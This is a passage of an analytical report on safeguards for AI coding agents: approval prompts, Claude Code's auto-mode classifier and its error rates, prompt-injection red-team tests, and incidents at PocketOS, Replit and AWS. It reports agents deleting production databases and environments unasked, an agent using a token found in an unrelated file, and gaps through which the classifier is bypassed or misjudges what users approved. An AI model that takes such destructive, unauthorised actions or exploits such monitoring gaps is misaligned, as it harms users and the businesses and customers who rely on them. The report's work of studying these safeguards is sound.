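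The answers are self-reported, and approving a familiar command without studying it can be reasonable. The survey also can't show that knowing about incidents causes carelessness, but it does weaken the idea that professional knowledge makes prompts a dependable safeguard for developers. Many people rely on a check they often skip, since 63% of respondents required approval or a warning before risky actions, more than used any other safeguard.

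*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied a task related to answering permission prompts, reviewing pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests written by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews from 2025. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects declined over those months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

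Either fatigue or growing trust could explain this. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. But they didn't measure whether the agents' code improved, and if it did, approving more of it with fewer comments would make sense. Pull requests also differ from permission prompts because they wait for hours, while a prompt holds up work in progress.

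If repetition causes the inattention, an obvious remedy is to ask less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a tiring reviewer to argue that sending a person more actions to review can make a system less safe. This result comes only from modelling, and Yan's experiment with real people complicates it.

Yan had a second group of 35 participants set standing rules before the simulated day began. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. On average they saw 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet they blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than people who decided every case. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

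Fewer prompts did not produce more careful answers. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger, but the experiment didn't test this. Yan also assigned some late recruits only to the group with rules, so the comparison is not fully randomised. Even so, the result suggests that cutting the number of prompts may not be enough.

Current products leave users few good alternatives. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that the only other choice is often an automated reviewer that users have little or no control over.

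### New and experienced users

People who have used Claude Code longer approve fewer actions one by one. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of its turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

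Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise. Beginners approve each step in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Because Anthropic sees the ability to intervene as what matters, it advises against rules that would require a person to approve every action. It thinks such rules would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

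The Decoder gave the change less weight, writing that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, since experienced users interrupted nearly twice as often but still did not interrupt about 91% of turns.

The increase may have other causes, some of which Anthropic acknowledges. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a setting they never liked. The data covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the February report had averaged around five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from the others from the start.

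Anthropic's own staff moved in the opposite direction on a related measure. From August to December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that people sometimes intervene less because the agent has become more reliable. The figures don't show how they would respond to a rare dangerous action, which a success rate can easily hide.

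In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason for interrupting Claude, at 32%, was to give it missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing a dangerous action was not among the five common reasons that Anthropic listed.

Wu and colleagues found a similar order of reasons for stepping in. Developers most often did so because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), and only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A higher interruption rate is therefore weak evidence of attention to safety. The figures don't prove that developers overlook dangerous commands, because such commands are rarer than misunderstandings.

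Many experienced developers still watch their agents work, so they don't look careless in these data. Among Wu's respondents, 57% said they follow the agent's output and intervene when needed. If an agent spends ten minutes building the wrong feature, a developer who is watching can stop it and discard the code, but watching works badly for a deletion that finishes in a second. Experienced users still supervise in a way that protects the quality of the work, but they have given up much of the supervision that could stop an irreversible action.

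Watching the agent also has practical limits. Salerno and colleagues found that 42.1% of respondents sometimes reduce or skip their review of the agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. A developer who comes back afterwards needs a record of what the agent did, but only 20% of Wu's respondents said they logged or audited agent actions.

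## Claude Code's auto mode as a replacement for user approval

In auto mode, a second model that Anthropic calls the classifier reviews Claude Code's actions. Since late September 2026, Claude Code has started in auto mode in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, unless the user or their employer chose a different mode. For most of these users, the classifier's quality now matters more than how carefully they read approval prompts.

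In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode caught many more dangerous commands than people did, but the experiment didn't compare auto mode with having no checks.

### What the classifier reviews

Much of what an agent does never reaches the classifier. Claude Code takes each action through a fixed order and stops at the first step that settles the matter:

1. The user's own rules come first. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a permission prompt, and an allow rule usually lets the action run.
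2. Claude Code then lets through actions that only read, along with edits to files in the project folder.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests, calls to connected tools and changes to files outside the project.

In the earlier example of the failing login test, Claude could read auth.ts and rewrite it without review. Anthropic accepts this because version control lets people inspect such edits afterwards. The command that runs the tests would go to the classifier unless the developer had a narrow rule allowing it. Edits to some project files, such as Claude's own settings, still get a review because they could loosen later checks.

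Auto mode suspends broad allow rules but keeps narrower ones in force. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule can let a destructive command through without the classifier checking it. For example, a rule that permits a cleanup script may also permit running it on the wrong folder. Developers can send nearly every shell command to the classifier instead, but that setting is off by default and delays routine commands.

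The classifier receives the user's messages, the actions Claude proposes and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code removes tool results because they can contain planted instructions, and it removes Claude's explanations because Anthropic worried that they could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. As a result, the classifier has less information. If Claude tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked the name up or invented it.

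Anthropic also tried leaving out the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

By default, the classifier trusts only the folder Claude is working in and the remote repositories connected to that folder when the session starts. Its long list of actions to block includes sending sensitive data elsewhere, deploying to production, deleting in bulk from cloud storage, and force-pushing, which overwrites a branch's history.

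The list keeps changing, and some changes loosen it. In March 2026, the default rules blocked pushes straight to the main branch. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode allows a push to any branch of the repository, including main, unless the branch's name marks it as a deployment target or the contents break another rule. The repository's own protections still apply, so the change has little effect on a company that requires a colleague's review before changes reach the main branch. A freelancer who never set up that requirement could find an unreviewed change on the main branch.

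### Approval through instructions

Users still authorise risky actions in auto mode, but through the wording of their requests. According to Anthropic, asking Claude to "force-push this branch" authorises a force push, but asking it to "clean up the repo" doesn't. A stricter rule blocks Claude from sending code or secrets to an outside party, however the request is worded. A user who wants to send them anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

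Users can also set limits in conversation, for instance by telling Claude not to deploy anything until they have looked at it. The classifier then blocks matching actions until the user lifts the limit. But it finds the limit by rereading the conversation at each check, and in a long session Claude Code condenses older messages to save space, which can remove the limit. If a developer tells the agent in the morning to stay away from the live database, that instruction may be gone by the afternoon. A deny rule in the settings would still be there, but the developer has to know to write one.

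### When control returns to the user

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and usually looks for another way to do the job. The user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent blocks. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Users can't change these thresholds. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action.

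A few actions go straight to the user for approval. Claude Code asks the first time Claude tries to read a file outside the project, and whenever a rule written by the user requires a prompt. In the terminal, it also asks before running a command that it recognises as deleting a critical directory, such as the user's home folder. If the user doesn't answer that prompt within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the command so that an unattended session can continue. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

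These are sensible ways to fail, but they work less well when nobody is there. A developer can start Claude Code from a script, where it can't ask the user for approval. In March, reaching the limit on blocks ended such a run, and Anthropic described the limit as the backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want. According to the current documentation, Claude now keeps working after reaching the limit, though the blocked action still doesn't run. Scripted runs start in manual mode by default, so this affects only people who have chosen auto mode for unattended work.

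Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions. That is much of its appeal, but some of those questions would have worked as safety checks. For example, "Do you want me to delete the remote branches too?" is a better safety check than most permission prompts.

### The error rates from March 2026

The classifier reviews actions in two stages. A quick filter gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. Anything it flags goes to a slower check, in which the model reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

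| Actions tested | Error measured | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts at exfiltration | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Suppose a team's agents take 10,000 actions, and 10 of them are dangerous because Claude oversteps. At these rates, auto mode would block about 8 of the dangerous actions and miss about 2. It would also block about 40 harmless ones, so about one block in six would stop a dangerous action.

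The quick filter alone would needlessly block about 850 actions and probably miss one dangerous action instead of two. Anthropic in effect accepted one more missed dangerous action in exchange for about 800 fewer interruptions. I think that's defensible, because that many needless blocks would drive people back to bypass mode. But it is a judgement about convenience, and a team working on a hospital's live database might have chosen differently.

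Real results will differ from this illustration, which takes its rates from different datasets and assumes that one team's work resembles all of them. The 17% rate represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, which leaves out any mishap that nobody noticed. This was also an early version. The default classifier model is now Claude Sonnet 5, and Anthropic has revised the rules many times.

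In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had approved. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR", and the classifier counted that as permission for a force push. In other cases, it treated approval of an earlier, similar action as covering a new one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

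This weakness matters in a replacement for user approval because the hardest part of the job is knowing what the user approved. An attentive user has an advantage there because she knows what she meant.

The number of blocks is weak evidence of how useful auto mode is. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the company Gusto include at least one block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 actions, all harmless, would have a 10% chance of at least one block.

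### Harm in real sessions

The most relevant later evidence comes from real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. Anthropic used only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was, and again from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

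Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action scoring 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These figures have an advantage over the tester experiment because the sessions involved people's own projects and actual damage. The manual group also presumably included developers with broad allow rules, so it reflects how people use manual mode in practice.

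However, 6.3% is a share of flagged sessions, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many sessions were flagged in each mode. Suppose people ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and ten in each contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. Such uneven flagging is plausible, since auto mode sessions can run longer and give the safety systems more to flag.

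Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional in May and June, and those who turned it on may have been more careful or had less at stake. So I think the comparison is decent evidence that auto mode doesn't make ordinary use more dangerous, and weaker evidence that it cuts serious harm by more than half.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, attack the classifier. Apollo spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then retested it and kept part of the test set secret.

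On the secret attacks, the new version of the classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and secret attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The secret attacks are the better test because Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to them. If the old version also missed 12% of the secret attacks, the new one missed nearly 8%. The improvement therefore looks real, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the stricter classifier also blocked more harmless work.

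The 7% figure comes from attacks built to find weak spots. It shows that someone looking for gaps could still find them, but it isn't an estimate of how often auto mode fails in daily use.

Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic also commissioned, wrote 72 prompt injection scenarios and ran each ten times. A successful attack would have caused the user irreversible harm in real life, such as stolen data or financial fraud. The tests used the versions of Claude Code and Codex current on 17 July 2026.

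| Product and mode | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| Claude Code, bypass mode | Anthropic's latest models, on average | 0.09% |
| Codex, with a model reviewing requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, full access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

Several of these models are no longer current. Anthropic made Opus 5.5 its default Opus model on 22 September and Fable 5.2 its default Fable model on 9 November. OpenAI has also released newer models and updated Codex's automatic reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

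The 0.09% attack success rate with permission prompts bypassed matters more for judging how well protected power users are than the zero under auto mode. If three Claude models each faced all 720 attempts, that rate amounts to two successes in 2,160. Auto mode could hardly improve on that, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves. Their training protected developers almost every time, even with every permission prompt turned off. At least for prompt injection, this counts against the claim that power users have weak protection.

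How well users are protected also depends on which product they use. Nearly one in five attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access, and having a model review its requests cut that rate by more than two thirds. The comparison isn't entirely fair to OpenAI, because its models did worse on browser tasks, and Trajectory Labs ran those through its own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic build into theirs.

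A result of zero is also less conclusive than it looks. The 720 runs cover only 72 different attacks, because the test repeated each scenario ten times. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the comparison, and attackers who can practise on the current model should succeed more often. Gray Swan's benchmark showed that attacks on Opus 4.7 succeed much more often when the attacker can adapt and try again.

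Three weeks after Anthropic published the results, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) relayed a report by the security researcher Johann Rehberger of an attack that got past auto mode with Opus 5 about 80% of the time. The attack shows that Trajectory Labs' result of zero in 720 doesn't mean the problem is solved, though it doesn't overturn that result, since most attackers won't find it.

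### No harm rate for bypass mode

The injection test also leaves out overeager actions, the classifier's main target. For those actions, the announcement compares auto mode only with manual approval and gives no harm rate for bypass sessions.

Users who bypass permission prompts matter most here. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was meant for this group and called it "a substantial improvement" for them. That is very likely true, but nobody outside the company can tell how large the improvement is, or how bypassing prompts compares with approving them manually.

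The missing rate for bypass sessions could be surprisingly low if most bypass users isolate the agent, as Anthropic advises. A low rate would suggest that most power users protect themselves by other means. If the rate were several times the 6.3% for manual sessions, it would be the best evidence yet that they don't. Anthropic could probably calculate it, since its safety systems presumably flag bypass sessions too.

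### From research preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in the week of 23 March 2026, according to its release notes. It was available first on the Team plan, and in *Auto mode for Claude Code* Anthropic promised it to Enterprise and API customers within days. Anthropic extended it to the Pro plan in the week of 18 May. In the first week of June, people using Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services could also opt in (Anthropic, 2026).

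On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Anthropic kept it optional for Enterprise and API customers to give administrators time to review the change. Auto mode became the default for those customers about six weeks later, with version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. According to Anthropic's changelog, that version came out after 23 September, and *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) already described the new default on 28 September. In late October, Anthropic also began making auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

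The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the software on 12 November, lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. That is still true in December. Manual mode remains the starting mode for scripted runs, programs built on Anthropic's agent toolkit, and organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health privacy law.

At launch, Anthropic recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. By August, it was making auto mode the default on people's own machines and advising personal review mainly for high-stakes changes to production systems. The classifier had improved since launch, but Claude Code's sandbox was still off by default, so little would contain a dangerous command that the classifier missed.

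The new default also doesn't automatically reach the people auto mode was built for, because anyone who had set bypass mode as their default kept it. Users who had never chosen a mode moved from permission prompts to the classifier. Willison, who doubts some of Anthropic's larger claims, agrees that this is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. Bypass users on the individual and Team plans see a one-time prompt offering to switch them, and they keep bypass mode if they decline. An employer can disable bypass mode for its whole staff, but a freelancer gets only the one-time prompt.

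## The deletion of PocketOS's production database

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. No attacker or planted text was involved. The incident began with a login problem, like one of the mishaps in Anthropic's internal log, but this agent found a key to a system that other businesses depended on.

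### What happened and when

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X the next day. The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a test version of the system where mistakes shouldn't reach customers. It encountered a credential mismatch and, although nobody had asked it to delete anything, tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.

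To do this it needed an access token, a string of characters that software uses in place of a password. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. The volume held the production database. Deleting it took a single request and nine seconds, and also erased the backups stored with the volume.

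Crane alerted Railway publicly within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, when he wrote his post, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup.

That is where the early reports of permanent loss came from. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage and the loss of months of data. Both details need correcting. Thirty hours is roughly the time between the deletion and Crane's post, and by then his customers were working again with large gaps in their records. The complete outage was shorter, though nobody seems to have published its exact length.

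The missing data took longer to recover. ABC News's Mason Leib, in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026), dates Crane's announcement of the recovery to Sunday 26 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reproduces the announcement dated 27 April, possibly because of a time zone difference. Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Railway reported recovering everything.

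Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Crane confirmed this and praised him. But they connected about two days after the deletion. It's unclear why that took so long. Crane's post doesn't clarify this, because it quotes a reply from Cooper ("That 1000% shouldn't be possible") but later complains that Cooper hadn't responded publicly.

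### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and posted its reply, which became the most famous part of the story. The agent wrote, "I violated every principle I was given," and listed its failings. Crane treated the reply as testimony, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing".

The agent's confession is weak evidence of its reasons. A language model asked about its motives generates a new answer from the conversation so far, which in this case presumably included the deletion, the rules against it and an angry founder's question. A different model that had no part in the deletion could have produced much the same confession from the same transcript. Models also tend to produce answers that users seem to want to hear. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* raises this tendency in connection with the agent's apologetic tone.

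Some of the reply could be checked against a full session log, which would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation or looked up which environment the volume belonged to, and whether anyone requested a deletion. It would be much harder to confirm the agent's statement that it "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging. If that is true, the agent was overeager in deciding to delete something and also made an honest mistake about what the deletion would affect. The explanation is plausible, but that is weak evidence because language models are good at producing plausible explanations.

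The software company ServiceNow reviewed the session log with Crane for *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* and reached a similar view of the confession. Its interviewer also asked whether the confession came from the original session or from a new one that had to interpret events afterwards. Crane's answer is in a video, not in the written article.

The agent's confession may even be too harsh. The rule it quotes against itself forbids destructive git (version control) commands unless the user asks for them, and deleting a volume at a hosting company isn't a git command. Any competent engineer would have understood that the rule's purpose covered the deletion too, but a filter that enforced its exact wording would have let the request through.

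### What could have stopped it

The model was partly to blame for the deletion, although ServiceNow, which sells software for governing agents, concludes that the architecture was at fault and the model didn't fail. A contractor who found a key in an unrelated drawer and used it to demolish a room would share the blame, even if the locks were poor. Still, at least four other protections could have prevented the loss, and PocketOS controlled only some of them.

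| Protection | Who controlled it | On 24 April | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limits on the token** | Railway designed the token types; PocketOS created and stored this token | It worked across the whole account | Railway promised to make the choice of token clearer |
| **A check or delay before deletion** | Railway | None for requests through the API | 48 hours to undo a deletion |
| **Separate backups** | Railway; PocketOS could also keep copies elsewhere | The customer's backups disappeared with the volume | Railway also delays deleting the backups |
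| **Cursor's safeguards** | Cursor, with settings and rules chosen by PocketOS | The command ran without a request for approval | Cursor announced no change |

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a token with narrower access. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by action, environment or resource, which made every token "effectively root", meaning unrestricted. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens already existed, including some tied to a single project and environment. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest type. But Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's design didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

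Crane seems to have been right that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted to particular actions, despite being wrong about environments. Railway's current documentation, *Public API*, lists account, workspace and project tokens and describes none as limited to a type of action, such as managing domains. A token limited to the staging environment would have contained the damage. But a production token, which PocketOS presumably needed if it was managing customers' web addresses, might still have been able to delete the production volume.

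The same documentation recommends account tokens for "personal scripts, local development" and explains that they have the broadest scope, but a developer's laptop is where a coding agent is most likely to find one. Employers can't rely on restricting people's accounts either. Railway lets them limit who can see which projects, but its *Access groups* warns that turning on this feature doesn't change what a workspace token can reach. Permissions were also central to the dispute over an outage involving Amazon's Kiro.

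Railway now encourages developers to connect agents through its MCP server, which uses short-lived credentials and a fixed set of tools, and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because the agent at PocketOS didn't use the tools Railway had built for agents. It used a token from a file, and could do the same today if an account token were still there.

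Users who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. In this case, the route that developers and their agents use had fewer safeguards than the dashboard. Railway had a reason for this, since automated deployment scripts rely on the API to carry out requests without further confirmation.

Crane wanted a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Railway instead extended the 48-hour delay to the API, and *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) gives this incident as the reason. I think the delay is the better fix because it doesn't break the scripts and developers approve nearly every prompt they see. A delay only requires someone to notice that the database is gone, and Crane noticed within minutes.

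Crane believed the backups were lost because Railway kept them in the volume they were supposed to protect. Abdelwahab said instead that the old API route had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He added that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up backups.

Railway had a way to recover everything, but its support left PocketOS believing for a weekend that three months of bookings were gone. PocketOS was also exposed because it had no recent copy outside Railway. Railway still warns in *Backups* that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", although deletions through the API can now be undone within two days.

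Other customers may not be able to recover their data the same way. In the support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the operator of a children's science education business asked Railway to check its disaster backups after someone deleted data inside a database. The reply was that the two cases were very different, because the PocketOS agent had deleted the volume itself. The new 48-hour delay wouldn't help in such cases either, because an agent that empties a database's tables leaves the volume in place and doesn't trigger the delay.

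In *Database Recovery*, another Railway customer, persone950, reported deleting a production database by mistake. Railway's support bot replied, "We don't recover data lost to user-initiated actions," and advised setting up backups or point-in-time recovery, which returns a database to an earlier moment. By September, according to Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026), developers could manage that recovery from the command line, and a restore created a separate service instead of overwriting the original. Point-in-time recovery is good protection against a bad command inside a database, if someone has set it up beforehand.

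Crane pointed out that Cursor advertises "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from altering production systems. He also listed earlier failures, including one in December 2025, after which a Cursor team member acknowledged a critical bug in how the product enforced its read-only planning mode. PocketOS also had its own project rules, but they were text for the model to read, and nothing in the software enforced them.

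According to ServiceNow, the agent never asked for permission. But the public accounts don't establish which approval settings PocketOS was using, so it's impossible to tell whether a Cursor safeguard failed or someone had turned it off. Developers can also misjudge what these settings do. In the forum thread *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, a user complained that Cursor's sandboxed mode ran any command in the workspace, even though the settings included a list of allowed commands.

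A sandbox that blocked network access, as Codex's does by default, would have stopped the request from reaching Railway. Sandboxes can also prevent accidental deletions on the user's own machine. In a July 2026 statement reproduced by Willison, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said that a handful of unexpected file deletions by GPT-5.6 had most often happened with full access on and no sandbox. In the Cursor forum thread *Cursor wiped out my hard disk*, a reply apparently from company staff acknowledged a known type of deletion bug on Windows, where Cursor had no sandbox isolation at the time.

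Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when PocketOS's data was recovered, and neither company appears to have published one since. Leib's article credits Cursor with new guardrails, but the guardrails it describes are Railway's.

### Replit's deletion nine months earlier

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, which also hosts software, reportedly deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent apologised for "a catastrophic failure on my part" and that Replit's chief executive responded. The incident clearly resembles the one at PocketOS, including the eloquent apology, which is no better as evidence than the one Crane received.

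Replit now provides separate development and production databases. If an agent works only on the development database, its mistakes shouldn't affect live data. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on every plan can return the development database to an earlier checkpoint. They can also restore the production database to a chosen point in time, with seven days of history on the Core plan.

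PocketOS already had that kind of separation, since its agent was working in staging. The separation failed because the agent could reach a token that worked in both environments. Replit was also better placed to fix the problem, because it supplied both the agent and the database. At PocketOS, the model, the agent, the hosting and the rules came from four different companies, and only Railway announced a fix.

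### The car rental firms

The deletion happened on a Friday afternoon. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. New customers' details and reservations from the previous three months were missing. Crane spent the day helping firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of PocketOS's newest customers no longer had accounts in the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them.

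Railway recovered the records, but too late to help the firms that Saturday. The recovery may also have created more work, because someone presumably had to merge the recovered data with whatever the firms had entered over the weekend.

Crane had chosen to use a coding agent and stood to gain from it. He told Leib that he was still "extremely bullish" on AI and would keep using it every day, though he added, "I thought we were protected." The rental firms had chosen a booking system, not Cursor or Railway, and couldn't have known that one of PocketOS's files contained a powerful token. They would not have seen any permission prompt or risk label, and the travellers at the counter were even further removed.

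The deletion complicates the claim that power users are the least protected. PocketOS did have fewer safeguards than someone using Railway's dashboard, and its AI agent could reach far more than a chatbot could. But PocketOS could have narrowed the token's permissions, kept another backup or changed Cursor's settings. Its customers could have done little in advance except keep their own copies of their bookings.

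## Incidents among engineers at Amazon and Meta

PocketOS was a small company that relied on other firms' tools. Amazon and Meta build their own agents, run their own systems and can afford far more security staff. Employees of both companies still had trouble with agents between December 2025 and March 2026, and both companies later said a person had made the mistake. Whether this explanation counts against the claim that power users lack protection depends on what the person could have done differently.

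### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, let the company's coding agent Kiro change a live system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and some customers lost a tool for tracking their cloud costs for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported this in *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), citing four people familiar with the matter.

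An environment is the running services and settings that software needs. Rebuilding one from scratch can be a sensible way to repair a broken test system that nobody relies on, but it is a bad idea for a system that customers are using. The public accounts don't explain what Kiro was supposed to fix, so it's hard to judge how strange its choice was.

The headline overstates what happened. The outage affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. Amazon told Reuters that the event interrupted a single feature and "not AWS generally".

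The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays more of the Financial Times's findings. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of whoever ran them and gave the tools that person's permissions. The engineers also didn't need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require. Staff described a second incident involving another assistant, Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

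Amazon responded with a public rebuttal, which GeekWire found unusually pointed. The two accounts differ less than the tone suggests.

| | Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| **Scale** | 13 hours without a system that customers use | An "extremely limited event" that prompted no customer inquiries |
| **Cause** | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to delete the environment | User error: a misconfigured role, which could happen with any tool |
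| **Permissions** | Kiro had its operator's permissions | The engineer's role was broader than expected |
| **Approval** | No second person had to approve | Kiro asks for authorisation by default; AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access |
| **Second incident** | It involved Amazon Q Developer at AWS | It did not affect AWS |

The only direct contradiction is in the last row. An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute is only over which part of the company it happened in. In its rebuttal, Amazon also calls the December interruption "brief" without giving its length, so it doesn't really challenge the 13-hour figure.

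### Whether "user error" is a different explanation

Amazon's explanation mostly agrees with its employees' complaint. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". A role at AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. Kiro inherited the excess permissions from the engineer. If the role was broader than expected, the engineer may not have known how much Kiro could delete, and whoever set up the role made the mistake.

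The explanations would conflict if the engineer had removed a working protection. Someone who turns off approval requests, or who reads a request to delete a live environment and approves it, has made an error in the ordinary sense. Amazon hints at such an error when it points to Kiro's defaults, but it hasn't said whether Kiro asked for approval that day or how the engineer answered. Even if the engineer approved the deletion, that wouldn't prove unusual carelessness, because approval fatigue affects developers in general.

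The claim that Kiro asks before taking any action by default is also only partly right. According to documentation updated in January 2026, the command-line version needs approval for everything except reading. But according to Kiro's *Autopilot*, the code editor version starts in a mode that changes files and runs commands without approval at each step, although Kiro's *Privacy and security* adds that commands the product doesn't recognise still need approval. Users can choose a Supervised mode, but Kiro's documentation describes it as "not a security control" because the agent has the same access in both modes. To restrict that access, it recommends other measures, including narrower credentials.

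AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* tells reviewers who arrive at "human error" to ask why the error was possible, since the answer may be a missing check. AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* warns against identifying only human errors and then providing no training or automation to prevent them. AWS seems to have followed this advice after the outage, because it introduced both staff training and mandatory peer review. The peer review suggests that AWS did not see one careless engineer as the whole problem, since training alone would have addressed that.

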